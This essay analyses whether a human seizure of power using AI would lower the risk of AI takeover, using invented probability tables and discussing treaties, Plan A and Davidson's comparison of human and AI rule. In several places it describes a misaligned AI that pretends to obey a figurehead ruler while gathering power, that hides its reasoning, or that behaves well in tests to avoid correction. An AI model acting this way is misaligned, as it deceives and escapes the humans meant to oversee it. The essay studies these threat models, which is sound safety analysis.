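Suppose somebody attempts a seizure anyway, it works, and the AI lets the human rule. In the discussion of the coup study, the participant who made the argument about trusting AI thought much less risk of an AI takeover would then remain, because the AI had been able to take over a country and had handed the power "right back" to the person who asked for it, so alignment seemed to be working.

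That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't mean that the seizure made the AI safer. Someone who safely crosses a frozen lake learns that the ice was probably thick, but the crossing was still dangerous and didn't make the ice any thicker.

Suppose there is a 40% chance beforehand that the AI is misaligned. Suppose also that an attempt leaves the human in charge in 80% of the cases where the AI is aligned, and in 20% of those where it is misaligned. Out of 100 attempts, the results would be:

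| | AI aligned | AI misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in charge afterwards | 48 | 8 | 14% |
| Human not in charge | 12 | 32 | 73% |
| All attempts | 60 | 40 | 40% |

An observer who sees a human in charge can lower their estimate of the chance of misalignment from 40% to 14%. But the bottom row is the same as it would be without any attempt to seize control. Most of the misaligned systems are now in the middle row, where the attempt went wrong.

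So someone deciding whether to attempt a seizure can't count the 14% as a benefit. It applies only to attempts that turn out well, and a plotter has to choose before knowing whether theirs will.

### The ruler as figurehead

Another participant doubted that success would show so much. A misaligned AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States with human help would have no obvious reason to stop finding humans useful the next day. It might keep the human leader in place while it gathered more power.

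In the example, suppose misaligned systems leave the human in charge in 60% of cases instead of 20%. That makes 24 such cases alongside the 48 aligned ones, so seeing a human in charge lowers the chance of misalignment only from 40% to 33%. If misaligned systems always left the human in charge for a time, the chance would rise to about 45%. Success would then be weak evidence of misalignment, because some attempts with an aligned AI would still fail for ordinary reasons.

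The first participant accepted the possibility but thought it raised a question of definition. Suppose the AI is virtually certain to end up in control eventually and keeps the human leader, who believes he is in charge, only because that is convenient for international politics. People could call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. If loss of control means humans can no longer correct or stop the AI, it has already happened, even though the AI still carries out the leader's orders.

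The ruler would have trouble finding out whether the AI was aligned. A misaligned AI waiting for a better moment to act would obey any order that barely set back its goals, just as an aligned one would. A more revealing test would be to order it to shut down, or to hand its work over to people it couldn't influence. But a ruler who depends on the AI to stay in power would risk being overthrown by running that test.

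Time might provide some evidence about whether the AI is misaligned. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 30% chance each year of getting rid of its figurehead. If the chance of misalignment starts at 33%, three years without this happening would lower it to about 15%. But if the AI were waiting for something definite, such as enough robots to do without human workers, the years before that point would provide no evidence.

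Even an AI that really was loyal would provide only limited reassurance about its successors, because the ruler's researchers might train the next system differently and it could turn out misaligned. A trustworthy AI could be a real help in checking the new system, but the researchers would still have to do the checking.

### The futures a seizure replaces

The same evidence affects how much a successful seizure could reduce the risk. The reader who thought a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity assumed it would prevent an AI takeover. The participant who made the argument about trust replied that a human takeover would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If an AI was loyal enough to hand power to a human, alignment was probably going fairly well, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

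More invented numbers show how much this matters. In the first version of the example, the successful attempts involve 48 aligned and 8 misaligned systems. Suppose that if nobody attempts a seizure, a misaligned system leads to loss of control 70% of the time and an aligned one 5% of the time. The overall risk without an attempt is then 31%. But among the 56 cases where a seizure would succeed, only 8 would end in loss of control without one. Applying the 31% average to those 56 cases gives about 17, more than twice the true number.

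Success therefore lowers the risk by at most 8 percentage points. It doesn't lower the risk at all if the 8 rulers with misaligned AI turn out to be figureheads, even if the other 48 never lose control.

The attempts that go wrong add to the risk. Of the 32 misaligned systems in those cases, about 22 would have led to loss of control without an attempt. Suppose the opportunity a seizure gives them raises this to 28. The total risk is then 37% if the new rulers never discover that their AI is misaligned and 29% if they always discover and fix it, compared with 31% without an attempt. For the seizure to lower the risk, the new rulers would have to be very good at noticing that the AI they depend on is only pretending to obey them.

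The participant's reply is weaker if the race would stay dangerous even when the first powerful AI is aligned, because a rival might build a misaligned one a few years later. Dewey's arithmetic about repeated projects gives a reason to expect this. Suppose an aligned system at the time of the attempt still leaves a 40% risk of losing control later in the race, instead of 5%, and everything else stays the same:

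| Later risk if today's AI is aligned | No attempt | Attempt, rulers never fix misaligned AI | Attempt, rulers always fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 37% | 29% |
| 40% | 52% | 41% | 33% |

In the second row, a seizure lowers the risk even if some rulers are figureheads. But both rows leave out any further risk to a ruler with aligned AI, and any danger that a failed attempt adds to the race for everyone else. The risk falls in the second row because the seizure stops later projects, so the improvement disappears if a foreign rival survives or the ruler builds the next system just as carelessly.

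## Ending the race without seizing power, and what a seizure would cost

All of these comparisons assume that the race goes on if nobody seizes power. But companies and governments could slow it by lawful means. If there is a decent chance they will, the baseline is safer than an unrestrained race, and there is less risk for a seizure to remove.

### Many institutions instead of one

Critch proposes a "pivotal process" as an alternative to a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he imagines a global "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it in their own territory.

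Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier because it avoids the fear and distrust that a laboratory planning to act alone would create. He admits it would require solving many coordination problems, and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how anyone would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked who would control the weapons that enforced the rules, and whether those people would stay friendly to everyone else. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Another commenter asked how often the system would raise false alarms, and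 whether it would attack computers in China or Russia if the rogue AI appeared to be there.

Those are fair questions, and trying to answer them does make the immune system start to look like a world government. But they weaken Critch's example more than his general idea. National laws, chip controls and inspections would also be a process with many participants, and people can work out in some detail what it would involve.

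### What one company or one country can do

A developer that is ahead can slow down until its rivals have nearly caught up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this without an agreement or anyone's permission, and nobody gains power over anyone else. But the developer gains only as much time as its lead, which may be short if everyone is racing to get ahead.

A developer can also drop out by slowing down or stopping, even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith suggests that the company may think it wrong to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, may hope to take a little pressure off the others, or may want to act as it thinks every company in its position should. It could also assign its staff to safety research and give the results away. That would help somewhat, but the companies still racing would keep building dangerous systems.

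Carlsmith is more hopeful about the kind of domestic regulator described earlier, which approves new systems but builds none. He thinks a basic job of the state is to solve problems that private companies can't solve by coordinating among themselves. He points out that AI companies currently have to prove far less about safety than nuclear power companies or airlines do. He would require any company whose mistakes could kill everyone to make a safety case at least as detailed as those industries must make.

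A regulator of this kind could stop American companies from racing each other without the dangers of a coup. It couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory, but neither could someone who had seized power only in the United States.

### Agreements between countries

There is no world state to regulate countries the way a government regulates companies, and Carlsmith isn't sure anyone should want one. Countries have weaker tools, such as export controls and treaties with inspections. He places the ways of combining these tools on a spectrum, from every country taking part voluntarily to a single country becoming powerful enough to impose restraint on the rest.

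Carlsmith discusses two proposals that are far apart on this spectrum. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente" of democracies that would secure its chip supply, deny chips to its adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce a slowdown, though Amodei was not writing mainly about safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a treaty that the United States and China would join willingly. It would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

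The line between voluntary and imposed restraint isn't always clear, because countries may sign a treaty partly out of fear. Carlsmith thinks threats may have a place even in a cooperative agreement, in case a country expels the inspectors and starts building again. Countries could put their approved data centres where others could easily attack them, so that each would know it had little to gain by cheating. But an agreement that relies more on force carries a greater risk of war.

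### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*.

Under the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China, along with the rest of the world, would first declare all their computing infrastructure. They would then stop training new models, while people kept using existing ones. After long negotiations, training would resume under a regime called "Total Research Transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

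Carlsmith points out that a country can't prove its next system is safe without revealing how it built it. Plan A would avoid this problem by publishing the algorithms, which would leave no such secrets to protect. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal at heart, and says its attraction is that each country could take the time it needed without worrying that the other was cutting corners. But the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms, and any hidden project could read them too. The deal would then depend heavily on how well the two governments could keep track of chips.

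Plan A would still allow some progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If weaker AI can do that much, people would give up less by waiting for superintelligence than they would under a complete halt.

Continued progress also makes hidden projects less dangerous. In an online discussion of the plan, one participant considered a stricter version, in which governments dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little military advantage if everyone else's technology was also improving, but might gain a lot if that progress had stopped. A sole controller who halted all AI development would have the same problem.

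The summary concedes that the initial pause can't stop every covert project, and that the danger from these projects grows the longer the pause lasts. People could also fail to act on what inspectors find. One critic noted that monitoring works in most of the failure scenarios the plan itself lists. In those scenarios, regulators defer too much to the companies, officials approve systems because they underestimate the risks, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares the others to respond.

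There may not be long to arrange any of this. According to a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028.

### A one-month convention

Will MacAskill's idea for a global convention, dated January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, would require much less of governments at the start. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion seemed to be starting. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to help decide when that was.

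During the month, countries would negotiate treaties on the questions an intelligence explosion would raise, including whether to limit further AI development, how much to spend on safety, who may have superintelligence, and how democracy could survive once armies and police forces no longer need people. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own development and didn't use the time to steal American models. MacAskill expects the United States would still make most of the decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

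The idea depends on the pause being short. A country with a lead of several months could stop for one month and still be ahead, and joining the talks would give its rivals a reason not to attack it or steal from it in the meantime. Leaders would also understand the danger better by then and have better AI to advise them. If they needed more time, they could extend the pause.

A month is far too short to make AI safe, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the treaties. If foreign rivals kept going and METR's trend held, their systems would be able to handle tasks about 21% longer at the end of the month than at the start. MacAskill worries that the treaties might have no force, because the United States could soon become powerful enough to ignore them. As a partial answer, he suggests that the negotiators could include means of enforcement, such as a requirement that any further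 development be international. He presents the idea as unfinished and doesn't plan to pursue it.

The panel would also find it hard to time the pause, which would have to come before AI became dangerous and before one country had far outgrown the others, but late enough for politicians to believe that something extraordinary was about to happen. One reader objected that the experts might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

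### If nobody slows down

Restraint so far has mostly been voluntary and brief, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House accord doesn't require companies to slow down.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a letter calling for the ability to "pace the frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reports that 1,095 people had signed, about 4% of the workforce, though he thought the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. Before AI agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, Mowshowitz would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it seemed too early. But he had long wanted governments and companies to prepare so that they could slow down if necessary.

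Pessimists think lawful restraint will achieve little, and they may be right. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but they say that the political will doesn't yet exist and that further progress in AI could make the treaty less effective. If no lawful restraint is going to happen, a seizure should be compared with the race continuing, and it doesn't help to tell someone who wants a seizure that a treaty would be better.

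Ruling out lawful restraint completely takes a lot of confidence, however, and even a modest chance of it can change whether attempting a seizure is worthwhile. One of the earlier illustrations had a 30% risk from the race and a 27% risk from an attempted seizure, assuming that failure would leave the race no worse than before. Suppose governments might also end the race lawfully, and that this would lower the risk to 10%, the same as a successful seizure. The attempt then stops being worthwhile once the chance of a lawful agreement reaches 15% if a failed attempt would eliminate that chance, or 25% if a failed attempt would leave it intact.

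Carlsmith thinks people are often too quick to dismiss international restraint because they judge it by today's politics. Opinion could change a lot as AI starts to transform people's lives and the evidence of danger becomes more direct. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: in the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. Countries can make enormous efforts when they believe their survival is at stake, but it is much less clear whether they will believe it in time.

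The reason for the pessimism also matters. Someone who thinks governments will never agree has a reason to prefer a plan that doesn't need their agreement. But anyone who doubts that inspectors could find all the hidden projects should expect a usurper to miss some too. A usurper with much better AI might find more of them than today's inspectors could, but the governments of the countries being searched would have strong reasons to help hide them.

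### How lawful restraint can concentrate power

Lawful restraint, like a seizure, may put too much power in too few hands. This is Carlsmith's main worry about it. He isn't much concerned about a company that drops out of the race, or about a domestic regulator, since governments can already stop new drugs and aircraft.

The danger grows when countries try to restrain one another. Carlsmith gives three main reasons:

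- There is no neutral party to decide who may build what, so the body that approves new AI may also end up controlling it. Countries might merge their work into a single project, for example.
- If one country enforces the rules on everyone else, it needs overwhelming military power, probably with the help of AI, and could use that power for other purposes.
- The commercial and military rewards of breaking the rules would be so large that the enforcers might need to be more intrusive than any existing arms control body, especially if they tried to police research as well as chips.

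Domestic politics could push the same way. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would take over the private companies developing superintelligence, and could find the legal authority to do so. Even if it were lawful and meant to prevent an AI takeover, this could make a coup easier. It would create a single national project under the head of state, and Forethought's coup study warns that a project far ahead of all others is a tempting base for a coup.

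Another danger is that democracies slow down while dictatorships keep going. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A country that regulated its own companies while a rival raced ahead could lose its lead, and the rival could gain permanent military and economic dominance.

But the race also concentrates power, since whoever wins may be able to dominate everyone else. Slowing down would give societies time to work out how to keep their checks and balances once AI does most of the work. It could also appeal to governments that don't believe AI will escape control but fear that one country will use it to dominate the others. The designers of an international regime could divide oversight among several independent bodies, make the regime's powers expire unless countries renewed them, and require it to work in the open. In the 2025 version of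 their paper, Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whether restraint makes concentrated power more or less likely overall, and the answer probably depends on the plan. A successful seizure would certainly concentrate power, whereas restraint might do so if its safeguards failed.

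### When a human ruler would be the lesser evil

Someone might accept that harm if an AI takeover would be far worse. The reader who defended human takeovers in the discussion of Forethought's coup study compared the two by supposing that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future and a human takeover only a tenth of it. In that case, the reader argued, making a human takeover a little more likely is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10%.

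To see where the 10% comes from, let

- h be how bad a human takeover is, as a fraction of how bad an AI takeover is;
- d be the share of the futures replaced by a human takeover that would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover.

On average, a human takeover loses h in value and prevents a loss of d, so it is worth having if d is greater than h. The reader used the overall chance of an AI takeover for d, but admitted in a footnote to the comment that this is correct only if a human takeover replaces good and bad futures in proportion to how likely they are.

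Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup study, disagreed with that assumption. If successful seizures mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over, d is lower than the overall chance of an AI takeover. Another participant suggested that the futures a coup replaces might instead be more dangerous than average. If a coup is possible in the United States at all, society has probably neglected precautions, such as good security and audits of AI systems, that also protect against AI takeover.

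In the earlier example of 100 attempts, d was about 14% (8 of the 56 successful seizures), which is less than half the overall risk but above 10%. The reader's calculation leaves out the attempts that go wrong, some of which hand control to a misaligned AI. The table includes these attempts and shows how bad human rule could be, relative to an AI takeover, before attempting a seizure would do more harm than good.

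| Later risk if today's AI is aligned | Rulers never fix misaligned AI | Rulers always fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The attempt is never worthwhile | 4% as bad |
| 40% | 23% as bad | 34% as bad |

In the top row, seizing power would not be worthwhile if human rule were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, even if every new ruler found and repaired misaligned AI. In the bottom row, where the race stays dangerous for years, the attempt would be worthwhile even if human rule were twice as bad as the reader supposed. The table assumes that a future with no takeover loses nothing and that failed attempts do no other harm. If the second assumption is wrong, the table somewhat overstates the case for a coup.

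### Who would rule

The reader's value of one-tenth for h is only an assumption. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, Tom Davidson argues that a human takeover might be the worse outcome, which would make h greater than one.

Davidson starts by comparing an average AI with an average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor their behavior, and even their thinking, far more closely than any society can monitor its members. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than most people do.

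But neither an average AI nor an average person would take over the world. If an AI did, its training must have gone badly wrong. Davidson considers this only moderate evidence that the AI's values are bad. Whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it accepts human correction, and developers might fail to teach it to accept correction while still teaching it to care about people.

Davidson expects that the few leaders who could seize power and did so would be self-obsessed and have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others and a lack of remorse. People can also be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. Even a few such people could matter a great deal. If one leader in twenty is cruel, and cruel leaders are ten times as likely as the others to seize power, about a third of those who seize it will be cruel.

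Someone who seized power only to stop the AI race might be better than this. But one participant in the discussion of the coup study doubted that many people who seize power would have that motive, and an ambitious leader could easily claim it.

Davidson also gives reasons why human rule might be less bad than AI rule. A ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people. Rulers make foolish mistakes that a very capable AI wouldn't, but they could ask an AI for advice. And developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources more than kindness. If such a system took over, it might fill the future with things no human would value. On balance, he still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

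### Replies to Davidson

Many readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were unconvinced. One said in the forum discussion that Davidson's own arguments pointed to human takeover being the better outcome, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Several readers thought he put too much trust in current systems' good behaviour. They argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals were, to earn rewards and avoid correction, so its kindness would be weak evidence of what it would do with power. In reply to a similar doubt, Davidson had said he expected Claude to stay nice even if it knew it had complete power over someone. Another reader asked whether anyone had evidence that it wouldn't.

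The evidence since then favours the critics somewhat. Davidson's argument relied on developers being able to watch an AI's thinking, which is harder if the most advanced models sometimes hide it, as Mills's sources say. Anthropic's reward-seeking model also showed that good behaviour in some tests can be misleading, though this doesn't establish what an AI would do after a takeover.

Another objection was that an AI would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, while an AI with unintended goals might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. One reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and a dictator who could replace people with AI might decide he didn't need most of them. The objector replied that most human desires, including the desire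 to be feared, require other humans, and that extinction is permanent, while a world under a terrible ruler can still change.

Other readers pointed out that dictators have to sleep and eventually die, which has ended many tyrannies. This may not end a tyranny backed by superhuman AI, because AI systems could guard the ruler around the clock and the ruler might find a way to live far longer.

The most useful reply for judging a seizure was that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If alignment is easy, an AI that took over would probably have fairly good values and could well rule better than the sort of person who stages a coup. But the danger of losing control would also be smaller, so a seizure would bring little benefit. If alignment is hard, an AI takeover would probably be worse than rule by most human dictators, and preventing one would matter a great deal.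 But the plotters would have to carry out the seizure with an AI that was probably misaligned too.
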